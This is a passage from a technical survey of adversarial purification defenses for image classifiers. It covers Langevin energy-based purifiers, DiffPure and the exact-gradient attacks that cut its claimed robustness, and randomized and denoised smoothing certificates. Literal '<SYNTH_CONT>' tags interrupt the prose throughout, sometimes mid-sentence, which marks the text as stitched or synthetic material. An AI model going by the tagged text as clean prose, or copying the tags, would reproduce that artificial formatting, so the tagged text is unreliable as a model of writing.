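| BPDA, adaptive steps | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.67% | 55.10% |
| Exact gradient, fixed steps | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 8.43% | 6.08% |
| Exact gradient, adaptive steps | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.84% | 6.08% |
| BPDA | ℓ2 0.5 | 63.33% | 73.13% |
| Exact gradient | ℓ2 0.5 | 41.96% | 41.76% |

The 6.08% is 31 of 510 images, so the margin of error is about two percentage points, far too small to affect the comparison with BPDA. Two versions of PGD with different step-size rules ended at exactly the same figure, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky setting. With BPDA, however, changing the step-size rule alone moved accuracy by five points.

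More validation runs raised accuracy under fixed-step BPDA but lowered it under the exact-gradient attack at the same budget. Under BPDA, the correct label still led on average for many of the images that a single run misclassified. The exact-gradient attack made a wrong label lead on average, so purifying an image more times made the error more likely instead of correcting it.

The defense kept much more of its accuracy under the ℓ2 attack than under the ℓ∞ attack, mainly because the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is less than a third of the Euclidean length that the ℓ∞ budget allows. Its 41.8% accuracy is still poor, since Wesego and Rooshenas list two adversarially trained networks at 85% and 86% under the same ℓ2 limit.

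At ℓ∞ 8/255, the smooth version of the long-run defense therefore did about as well as PixelDefend, which had 9% accuracy under BPDA. It did far worse than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has 44% under AutoAttack.

### Why the original network escaped

Du and colleagues also re-tested the original energy network, using BPDA with adaptive steps and 50 validation runs. Its robust accuracy was 53.5%, compared with 55.1% for the smooth network, so the two were nearly the same under this attack.

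They did not attack the original with exact gradients, because its Leaky ReLU units make these equal to the BPDA gradients. Leaky ReLU has a slope of 1 above zero and 0.05 below. The smooth replacement is

s(x) = 0.51x + 0.49 · √(x² + 0.01²) − 0.0049

Its slope rises from 0.02 to 1, almost entirely between x = −0.03 and x = 0.03. At any larger scale, the function is hard to tell apart from leaky ReLU. Leaky ReLU's slope changes by almost as much, but the whole change happens at a single point, where automatic differentiation doesn't capture it.

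Du and colleagues offer a second reason for the difference, which is much less convincing than the second derivatives. They note that a gradient passing through five Leaky ReLU layers on the negative side is multiplied by 0.05 at each layer, which shrinks it to about 0.0000003 of its original size. But the smooth function's slope on that side is only 0.02, so by the same reasoning its gradients should shrink even more, and the attack on the smooth network should have been weaker.

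The 53.5% may reflect robustness or obfuscation, but the gradient that produced it is certainly obfuscated. EOT relies on the gradient of an average being equal to the average of the gradients, which holds only if each run's output changes continuously with the input. It fails for a random function that returns 1 if x plus some noise is above zero and 0 otherwise. Each run has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the slope is undefined. The average over the noise rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as x increases, but an attacker who averages the slopes of a million runs will still conclude that x has no effect.

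The Leaky ReLU sampler has a milder form of this problem. Whenever a small change in the image pushes a unit across zero, the energy's slope jumps, and so does the sampler's path. The average over many runs reflects those jumps, but the average of the gradients omits them. So even with unlimited memory and replicates, an attacker using standard automatic differentiation would not obtain the gradient of the averaged classifier that the defense uses. Athalye and colleagues would call these shattered gradients.

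This doesn't settle how many adversarial examples the original network has, but circumstantial evidence suggests many. The two networks share a design, protect the same kind of classifier and score about the same on natural images and under BPDA. It is unlikely that replacing a sharp corner with a bend 0.06 wide turned a robust purifier into one that fails on more than nine images in ten.

However, retraining produced a different network. Energy models are delicate to train, as the switch from Adam to SGD in the original recipe showed, and the smooth version may have learned flatter valleys or lower barriers between classes with little effect on natural accuracy. Du and colleagues did not report any comparison of the two energy functions, such as how the images from each look after very long runs.

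### Tests that would decide the question

The quickest test would be to run the adversarial images made on the smooth network through the original network. Du and colleagues had already saved the images, and validating all 510 at 27 seconds each would take less than four hours, but their paper doesn't include this test.

If accuracy fell well below 53.5%, this would show that the original network has adversarial examples that BPDA misses. An attacker would then only need to train a smooth copy, as Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders to defeat MagNet. If accuracy stayed high, the result would be harder to interpret, because adversarial examples are often weaker against a network other than the one they were made for, as Mądry and colleagues found.

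Wesego and Rooshenas ran a transfer test of this kind on their own purifier. They used images with low-frequency perturbations that had reduced another purifier, built on the same diffusion model, to 0% accuracy. Their purifier scored 94.7% on those images, but only 90.1% when they ran the same kind of attack on it directly. The transfer test therefore overstated its accuracy under direct attack, although the smooth and original energy networks are much more alike than those two purifiers.

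A second test would keep the original weights and run the Leaky ReLU sampler forwards as usual, but compute the second derivatives as if every unit used the smooth function. This is still BPDA, applied to the activation function instead of the whole purifier. Athalye and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the steps of thermometer encoding with a ramp. The attack would take about as long as the one on the smooth network. Because the network is not retrained, a different energy function could not explain a large drop in accuracy. The attacker might have to try several widths for the bend, since a very narrow one would still have no effect on most runs.

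Gradient-free attacks such as SPSA do not compute derivatives. They compare images a finite distance apart, so they can detect changes in slope that automatic differentiation misses.

The SPSA attack in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses 100 random directions for each gradient estimate, so it needs 200 loss values. If each value averages 20 purification runs, one attack step takes 4,000 runs, compared with 20 for BPDA. At the speed Hill and colleagues reported, a 100-step attack would take about 14 hours per image on one graphics card. The attack also shifts each colour value by only 0.001, a quarter of one brightness level, and the sampler's randomness would hide the effect of such a small shift. A larger shift would help, but the attack would still be slow, and its failure would be inconclusive.

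Another useful check is to raise the perturbation budget until the attack should succeed on every input. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* did this for two purifiers on ten web pages. At 128/255, enough to turn any page uniform grey, the purifiers still scored 30% and 35%. Unless guessing does about that well on the task, the attack was missing adversarial examples. Running the same sweep with BPDA on the original energy network would show whether BPDA fails even where adversarial examples must exist.

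Du and colleagues leave defenses with non-smooth activations to future work. As of early December 2026, their paper appears to have no published reply or independent replication. The midrun model, which scored 56.7% on CIFAR-10, has so far been tested only against BPDA with EOT, so its robustness is equally uncertain.

### What remains of the chaos argument

The experiment on the smooth network is close to a direct test of Hill and colleagues' argument that the sampler's chaotic dynamics defeat gradient-based attacks. The fixed-step versions of BPDA and the exact-gradient attack used the same sampler, number of steps and 20 replicates, and differed only in whether the gradient included the second derivatives. Accuracy was 49.8% under BPDA, which omits them, and 6.1% under the exact-gradient attack. If chaos had made gradients useless, including the second derivatives would not have lowered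 accuracy this much.

Strong chaos should have hurt the exact gradient more. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.01, the product of 1,500 Jacobians would stretch some directions by a factor of about three million, and those directions would differ from one noise sequence to the next. An average over 20 such gradients would consist mostly of the largest one or two and would not give a useful direction. Since the attack worked, the gradients from different runs must have agreed reasonably well. Hill and colleagues had also suspected that second derivatives make gradients through a sampler less informative, but on this network they made them more informative.

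This doesn't rule out that the original sampler is chaotic, as Du and colleagues did not measure the Lyapunov exponent of the smooth sampler. But the exponent describes how an infinitesimal difference between two starting images grows. On a Leaky ReLU network, where every Jacobian is the identity, such a difference neither grows nor shrinks, so the exponent is zero. A positive value measured on such a network must come from differences large enough to cross the kinks in the energy. The sampler really does behave this way, but the attacker's gradients don't reflect it.

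The result also weakens the stronger of the two explanations, that long sampling erases the attack while preserving the class. If the smooth sampler had erased the perturbation within each basin, no attack could have moved the averaged prediction on so many images. The exact gradient must have found changes that fade slowly because they lie along flat directions, changes that push the image over a ridge into another class early in the run, or both. Purifying the saved images for several thousand more steps would help distinguish the two, because a slowly fading perturbation would eventually disappear, while an image that had crossed into the wrong basin would usually stay there.

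## Diffusion purification: the same idea with a stronger generative model

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a purifier built on a diffusion model, and claimed a robust accuracy of 70.64%. The exact-gradient attack that left the long-run energy-based defense with 6% accuracy reduced DiffPure's to about 42%, a large drop but a smaller one than most purifiers have had.

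### Adding noise and removing it again

A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual destruction of an image. Its forward process mixes an image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The factor ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, which is usually step 1,000. A network ε_θ receives the noisy image and the step number, and learns to predict the noise by minimizing ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖². This is the denoising score matching that Yoon and colleagues used, carried out at every noise level. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeats

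xₜ₋₁ = ( xₜ − βₜ/√(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t) ) / √(1 − βₜ) + √βₜ · ξₜ

where βₜ is the variance of the noise that the forward process adds at step t, and ξₜ is fresh Gaussian noise.

DiffPure uses only the first part of this schedule. It adds noise to the attacked image up to a chosen time t*, runs the reverse steps back to time zero, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* = 0.1, which is 100 of the schedule's 1,000 steps.

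Like Defense-GAN, DiffPure uses a generator trained only on clean images. Because it starts from the noisy input instead of searching for a latent code, it preserves the general layout of the image and can't get stuck at a bad code.

DiffPure is closer to Langevin sampling, since both follow a learned score and add fresh noise at each step. The Langevin defense uses one energy function throughout and gradually reduces the perturbation over 1,500 small steps. DiffPure adds a large amount of noise at once, then removes it using a different score estimate for each noise level. Nie and colleagues also tried Langevin sampling with their diffusion model's score for clean images, after searching for the best settings. Its robust accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 70.6% for DiffPure in the same test.

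### How much noise to add

More noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the object. Nie and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and adversarial images decreases steadily during the forward process. Enough noise will therefore remove the effect of any attack, but we can't tell from the theorem how much is enough.

A rough calculation suggests that 100 steps add far too little noise to hide the perturbation as a whole, although, as in Yoon and colleagues' defense, the noise does hide it at any single pixel. On the scale from −1 to 1 that these models use, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, while a perturbation that uses the full budget everywhere has a Euclidean length of 3.3. The noisy versions of the clean and attacked images are therefore about ten standard deviations apart. Bringing them within one standard deviation would take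 about 500 steps, which would shrink the original pixel values to 28% of their size and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.96. So at t* = 0.1, the reverse process has to remove much of the perturbation.

A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one:

‖purified − clean‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · Cₛ

Here δ is the perturbation, γ grows with t*, and C and Cₛ do not depend on t*. The first term is the full length of the perturbation, whatever the value of t*, so the bound gives no evidence that purification removes any of it. The last two terms describe the damage from the noise. The bound is also loose, since for CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1 the middle term alone is nearly eight times the length of the largest allowed perturbation.

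Raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered natural accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised accuracy under the BPDA attack from 77.4% to 81.4%. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a stronger attack and found that robust accuracy kept rising until about t* = 0.2, while natural accuracy fell throughout.

### The original claim

Nie and colleagues measured the 70.64% robust accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images at ℓ∞ 8/255, using AutoAttack with gradients averaged over 20 purification runs. The best adversarially trained network with the same architecture and no extra data had 65.24%. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure had 40.9% robust accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier, compared with 37.9% for adversarial training, and 44.4% with a WideResNet-50-2, compared with 39.3%.

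For these results, they used the gradient of the whole purifier instead of relying on BPDA. Ordinary backpropagation through the purifier takes too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which treats the reverse process as a continuous equation and obtains the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. This method recomputes the path instead of storing it, which keeps memory use constant. However, the gradient is correct only if the solver retraces the path accurately, and a solver that takes a limited number of steps makes errors.

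### What better gradients found

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a cruder one, attacking DiffPure with gradients from a shortened copy of the purifier. The copy removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, which makes it small enough for ordinary backpropagation. Under 200-step PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 74.4% when the same kind of attack used adjoint gradients.

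AutoAttack with the shortened purifier's gradients left accuracy at 63.6%, so the choice of attack also mattered. Liu, Liu and colleagues later found that a bug in AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses had made diffusion purifiers look more robust than they were (*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, 2024).

In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) recomputed the purifier in segments to save memory. They also added a second term to the attacker's loss, which pushes the reverse-process image away from the forward-process image at the same noise level. This term was meant to give the attack a useful signal partway through the purifier, in case the classifier's gradient vanished during backpropagation. They reported robust accuracy of 46.9% on CIFAR-10 and between 28% and 33% for three ImageNet classifiers.

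DiffAttack's result has held up poorly. When Du and colleagues purified each of its adversarial images 50 times and averaged the outputs, accuracy was 61.6%. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) reimplemented the attack with corrected gradients and found that its extra loss made no difference on CIFAR-10. With one ImageNet classifier, the extra loss weakened the attack, raising accuracy from 32.8% to 42.2%.

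Kassis and colleagues blame errors in earlier code for some of the disagreement between evaluations. For example, a widely used software library rounds the time steps, so an attack could evaluate the network at slightly different times on the forward and backward passes.

| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64% |
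| Lee and Kim | 200-step PGD, gradients of a shortened purifier | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | Extra loss on intermediate images | 46.88% |
| Liu and colleagues | 20-step PGD, exact gradients | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues | 200-step PGD, exact gradients | 48.93% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact gradients, majority vote of 10 runs | 39.45% |
| Du and colleagues | 100-step PGD, exact gradients, average of 50 runs | 41.76% |

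These figures can't be used to rank the attacks, because Kassis and colleagues used 256 images and a larger classifier than the others, Du and colleagues used 510 images, and Liu and colleagues used 1,024. The choice of images can matter more than the attack. In another experiment by Du and colleagues, three trials on the same 60 images averaged 56.7%, about 15 points higher than on the 510 images. The trials differed by only about three points, so the purifier's randomness can't explain the gap.

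Most of the decline came in 2023, when Lee and Kim stopped using adjoint gradients. Exact gradients have since lowered accuracy by at most a few more points, which is close to the sampling error. By contrast, the energy-based defense's accuracy collapsed only when the attack included second derivatives.

On ImageNet, Du and colleagues measured 22% with the ResNet-50, about half the original figure, and 34% with the WideResNet-50-2, about three-quarters of the original figure. They tested only 100 images, so each result has a margin of error of eight or nine points. Kassis and colleagues measured 29.7% with the WideResNet-50-2, which is consistent with the 34%.

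BPDA broke PixelDefend but hardly works on DiffPure. Du and colleagues found that DiffPure's accuracy was 86.1% under BPDA and 41.8% under attack with exact gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) offers an explanation. Simple filters and JPEG compression leave an image nearly unchanged, so the identity function is a good substitute for them in the backward pass, but diffusion purifiers change the structure of even a clean image. The paper also suggests that these purifiers rarely restore the original image and more often smooth or redirect the perturbation.

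Against attacks that use exact gradients, DiffPure is about as robust on CIFAR-10 as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Its natural accuracy, 93.3% with 50 runs, is about six points higher. The best adversarially trained networks are now about 30 points more robust than either.

### One purification or many

Nie and colleagues intended DiffPure to purify each image once. Kassis and colleagues argue that this is unsafe because an attacker can often submit the same image again and needs the defense to fail only once. When they purified each image ten times and counted it as robust only if it was classified correctly every time, accuracy fell to 17.2%.

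This standard is very strict. If each purification of an attacked image has an 85% chance of giving the right label, all ten will be right only 20% of the time. The standard suits a spam filter that lets senders retry without limit, but it is a poor measure of whether the attack has changed the most likely label. A majority vote over the same number of runs tests that, and it gave 39.5%.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had also warned about resubmission in *DiffHammer*. They thought averaging gradients over all runs misleads the attacker, so they designed an attack that concentrates on the purifications most likely to fail. Kassis and colleagues found that, with corrected gradients, this attack beat the standard attack on DiffPure by only three images out of 256 under the majority vote.

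They also offer a theorem to explain why DiffPure fails. It describes the attack as making the diffusion model generate adversarial images, rather than merely getting a perturbation through it. The purifier's output does depend on its input, so an attacker can influence every reverse step. But the network's weights stay fixed, and the theorem doesn't quantify how far a perturbation of 8/255 can push the output, which only experiments can show.

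The most damaging experiment in *DiffBreak* dropped the limit of 8/255 on changes to each pixel. Its attack passes the image through a series of learned filters that change neighboring pixels together, and limits the result with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. Diffusion noise easily masks changes that vary sharply from pixel to pixel, but smooth changes over large areas survive it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications, and accuracy on ImageNet fell to zero. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did no better, at 0.8%. These figures don't belong in the table above because the attack can exceed the pixel limit, but a real attacker has no reason to respect that limit.

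### Does randomness do the work?

Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when they replaced the random reverse process with an equivalent one that adds no noise after the first step. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with exact gradients and a smaller diffusion model, and accuracy fell only from 47.3% to 42.2%. The adjoint method used by Nie and colleagues had probably worked tolerably well on the deterministic process but badly on the random one, which exaggerated the benefit of randomness.

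Liu and colleagues then asked how much robustness would remain if the attacker knew the random draws in advance. They ran 20-step PGD against the smaller model in four settings:

| What the attacker knows besides the weights | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| No random draws | 47.27% |
| The noise added at the start | 45.41% |
| The noise added during the reverse steps | 35.25% |
| All the noise | 16.80% |

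The version with a deterministic reverse process lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion purifiers mainly use randomness to evade the most effective attack directions and are weak at removing perturbations.

An attacker would rarely know the draws unless the defender's random seed leaked, but the experiment separates the robustness of DiffPure with fixed draws from the robustness that randomness adds. For any one set of draws, DiffPure is a fixed function, and an attacker who can target that function usually finds an adversarial example. Randomness protects the image because different draws have different weak directions. If N sets of draws had weak directions at right angles to each other, a perturbation aimed at their average would have only 1/√N of its length along each one, or a tenth for 100 sets.

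This benefit goes beyond obfuscation. A classifier that averages over many draws can be robust even if every individual draw is vulnerable, because no single small change affects enough of them. Liu and colleagues attacked 128 known sets of noise at once, which raised the loss much less than attacking a single set.

But they also recommend increasing the variance of the attacker's gradients, which would make EOT less effective. This improves the defense only if it also makes the averaged classifier more robust. Otherwise it just increases the computation needed to find adversarial examples, which is what Athalye and colleagues warned against.

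*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion, that most of the robustness comes from the denoising network. In its test, DiffPure had 88% robust accuracy with random noise and 67% with a single fixed seed, and alternating between three noise patterns restored the full 88%. However, 88% is almost DiffPure's natural accuracy, so the attack must have been weak, and the test shows little about what robustness would survive a strong one. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence on this point.

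Randomness can't be the whole explanation either. Du and colleagues tested purifiers whose diffusion models were trained on other datasets. One trained on pictures of food kept 82.8% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 7.7% robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was 35.5% with the same type of model trained on CIFAR-10, and 37.9% with one trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. All three purifiers are random, so the difference must come mostly from how well the model has learned the kind of image it is cleaning, as the original idea of purification would predict.

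### Attempts to improve on DiffPure

GDMP, an early modification, guides the reverse process towards the input image so that the output keeps more of that image's content. Lee and Kim showed that this can fail badly when the input is adversarial.

| Guidance in GDMP | Natural accuracy | BPDA | PGD through a shortened purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Towards similar pixel values | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
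| Towards similar local structure | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guidance made natural accuracy better and robust accuracy much worse, because it also brought back the perturbation. BPDA missed the effect completely.

MimicDiffusion generates its output from pure noise, using the input only as guidance. Its designers reported 92.7% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues found that the original evaluation left out the second derivatives through which the input affects the output, the same omission that had inflated CLIPure's results. With those derivatives included, a majority vote over 128 runs classified 25.8% of the images correctly.

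Lee and Kim's own defense purifies each image eight times, with little noise in the first rounds and more in the last two, and averages the classifier's outputs over ten such runs. It reached 55.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, nine points more than DiffPure under the same kind of attack. The attack used shortened versions of the purifiers, so one with exact gradients might lower that figure. Lee and Kim also put DiffPure's diffusion model in front of an adversarially trained classifier, as Nie and colleagues had recommended. Adding purification lowered the classifier's robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%.

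Other researchers retrain the diffusion model on adversarial images. Liu and colleagues compute perturbations that fool a classifier, reshape them to resemble Gaussian noise and train the model to remove them along with the ordinary noise. Under their 200-step exact-gradient attack, this raised DiffPure's accuracy from 48.9% to 55.8%. It also helped when the attacker knew all the random draws, so the model itself had become better at removing perturbations. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) train a model to go directly from a noisy adversarial image to the clean original. Both methods lose one of purification's main advantages, which is that the purifier can be trained without seeing any attack.

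The 2026 purifier TARO, by Wesego and Rooshenas, uses a diffusion model to optimize each image before classification. Under the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*, it remained substantially more robust than a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model. Optimization may work better than adding and removing noise, or the attack, which Kassis and colleagues designed for DiffPure, may not be well suited to TARO. An independent attack on TARO would help settle this.

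Hoang and colleagues' PurSAMERE uses fixed noise that the attacker knows, so it has to withstand attacks in the setting where Liu and colleagues' diffusion purifier kept only 16.8% accuracy.

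## Denoised smoothing: purification with a mathematical guarantee

Attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, but randomized smoothing provides a lower bound. It adds heavy Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that no perturbation shorter than a certain length can change that label, and showed how to calculate the length for each image. Denoised smoothing puts a purifier between the noise and the classifier, and the same proof applies.

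### From votes to a certified radius

Let f be any classifier, here called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P( f(x + σξ) = c )

where ξ is standard Gaussian noise in every colour value and σ sets its strength, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Suppose f gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability p_A, and the runner-up label with probability p_B. Then g also labels x + δ as A for every perturbation δ whose ℓ2 length is below the certified radius

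R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The radius grows with the noise and with the lead of the winning class. But more noise also makes f less accurate, which shrinks the lead.

The exact probabilities can't be computed for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. Their procedure guesses the winning class from 100 noisy copies, then counts how often that class wins on, normally, another 100,000. From that count it computes a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. If this bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Otherwise, it assumes the worst case for the runner-up, p_B = 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), with the lower bound used for p_A.

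Suppose σ = 0.5 and f labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The cautious estimate of p_A is 0.897, and Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, so R = 0.5 × 1.265 ≈ 0.63. With 99,000 votes for "cat", the radius would be about 1.15. Even a unanimous vote would certify a radius of only about 1.9, because 100,000 samples can't rule out a small share of other labels.

### Why the radius holds for any classifier

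The noisy copies of x form a round cloud of points. A perturbation δ moves the whole cloud by the length of δ without changing its shape. Among all base classifiers that give A a share p_A of the votes before the move, the proof finds the one that loses the most votes for A after it.

Moving the cloud makes points behind it less likely and points ahead of it more likely. The worst classifier therefore assigns A to everything behind a flat border, at right angles to δ and σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. After the move, A's share of the votes is

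Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This bound is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the cat example, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves "cat" with at least 60% of the votes, regardless of the network.

The flat-bordered classifier also shows that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about f, since its label flips just outside the radius. Neural networks are usually more robust than this worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a form of PGD, they succeeded on 17% of images at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% at twice that radius.

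### Why a better gradient can't overturn it

The proof covers every δ inside the radius, however the attacker finds it. No adversarial examples exist within a certified radius, whether the classifier's gradients are exact, obfuscated or missing. By contrast, evaluation with BPDA overstated the accuracy of the smooth Langevin defense because it missed adversarial examples that attacks using exact gradients later found. *RRISE* (2026) also contrasts certificates with empirical defenses, which remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

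The guarantee also holds when the defender receives only the attacked image. If the certified radius around that image exceeds the attacker's budget, the original lies within that radius, and g gives both images the same label. That label can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because the random sample may have been unrepresentative. The defender also has to draw the noise after the attacker has chosen the image, because the theorem doesn't cover a vote over noise patterns that the attacker already knows.

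### Adding a denoiser

An ordinary classifier performs badly on heavily noisy images, so its votes scatter and its certificates are small. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier f unchanged and put a trained denoiser D in front of it. The vote is then over the labels f(D(x + σξ)). The theorem makes no assumptions about the base classifier, so the denoiser and the classifier together can serve as the base classifier.

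Salman and colleagues' denoiser has an easier task than the earlier purifiers because it only has to remove Gaussian noise of known strength that the defender added. MagNet's reformer had to remove a perturbation that the attacker had designed to survive it. The denoiser can leave the attacker's perturbation in place, because the proof already accounts for the votes that perturbation can change. A poor denoiser lowers p_A and shrinks the radius, but it can't make a certificate false.

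Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level and compared two losses. One was the usual mean squared error between the denoised image and the original. The other, which they called the stability objective, was

average of ℓ( F(D(x + σξ)), f(x) )

where F gives the classifier's probabilities and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. It rewards the denoiser for preserving the label that the classifier gives the clean image, and it needs no true labels. On CIFAR-10, training with this loss from the start gave higher certified accuracy than using mean squared error alone or switching to the stability objective afterwards.

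With an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%. A network trained on noisy images reached 52%. When Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers, without access to the ResNet-50's weights, certified accuracy was 31%. They could therefore also protect commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose networks they could only query.

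### One step of a diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model. Smoothing adds noise to the full-strength image, while a diffusion model expects an image scaled down by √ᾱₜ. They therefore choose the time step t at which

σ² = (1 − ᾱₜ) / ᾱₜ

and multiply the noisy image by √ᾱₜ. The σ in this equation is on the model's pixel scale, which runs from −1 to 1 and doubles the noise. For σ = 0.5 on the usual scale, the equation becomes 1 = (1 − ᾱₜ)/ᾱₜ, so ᾱₜ = 0.5. The model then estimates the clean image in one step,

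x̂ = ( xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t) ) / √ᾱₜ

and an ordinary classifier labels x̂.

DiffPure takes many reverse steps, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better after one. The single-step images were blurry but mostly faithful. The usual multi-step process produced sharper images but invented details, which sometimes turned the object into something else. They attribute this to the fresh noise added at each step, which destroys information about the original. In support of this explanation, a multi-step sampler that adds no fresh noise raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy on denoised CIFAR-10 images from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1.0. However, it needed 35 passes through the diffusion model instead of one, which means much more computation when each certificate takes thousands of samples.

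Training on many noise levels explains part of the improvement over Salman and colleagues' denoisers. Carlini and colleagues trained one diffusion model only at σ = 0.5 and tested it at that level. A classifier labeled 60.1% of its denoised images correctly, compared with 72.3% for a model trained on the full range of noise levels.

### How much accuracy researchers can certify

The first table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four ℓ2 radii. Each entry uses the noise level that works best for that radius.

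| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Salman and colleagues | 56.0% | 41.0% | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| Carlini and colleagues, unmodified classifier | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| Carlini and colleagues, classifier tuned on denoised images | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

The unmodified classifier was a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger set of images. With a Wide ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 instead, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.7%. This guaranteed minimum is well above the 41.8% accuracy of the smooth long-run Langevin defense under an exact-gradient attack with the same ℓ2 budget. The best adversarially trained networks are about 85% accurate under attack at that budget, though without a guarantee.

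Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, report the strongest recent results for denoised smoothing. The denoiser's estimate differs from the clean image by σ times its error in predicting the noise, so at high noise levels the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. The researchers search for noise that makes the denoised image especially hard to classify, then train the classifier on the resulting images. The method therefore loses the advantage of leaving the classifier unmodified. The second table includes their ImageNet figures.

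| ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

The last row comes from only 100 images, so its margin of error is nearly ten points. Its result at radius 1.5 is not clearly better than the 53.0% that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already reported for *DiffSmooth*, another diffusion-based method. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues used a smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues. They certified 62.8% at radius 0.5, slightly below Carlini and colleagues' best figure, but 46.6% at radius 1.0, 11 points above the best figure for that radius from Carlini and colleagues. The new training method therefore seems to help most at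 larger radii.

The main alternative is a Lipschitz network, which is designed to limit how fast its outputs can change. If the logits can't move further than the input does and the top class leads by m, a single forward pass certifies a radius of m/√2, with no sampling and therefore no statistical error. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled these networks to between one and two billion parameters and improved on earlier ones by up to 8% at radius 1 on ImageNet. But Lipschitz networks need special training, whereas denoised smoothing can protect an existing classifier.

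### Small radii and weak ℓ∞ guarantees

An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one colour value by 255, or 1,000 values by 8 each. The standard ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74. To cover every ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε, an ℓ2 certificate needs a radius of ε√d, where d is the number of colour values in the image.

A radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 therefore guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of about 2.3/255. On ImageNet, with 150,528 values per image, the same radius covers 0.33/255, less than one brightness level. Certifying the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would take a radius of about 6.1, twice the largest in the table.

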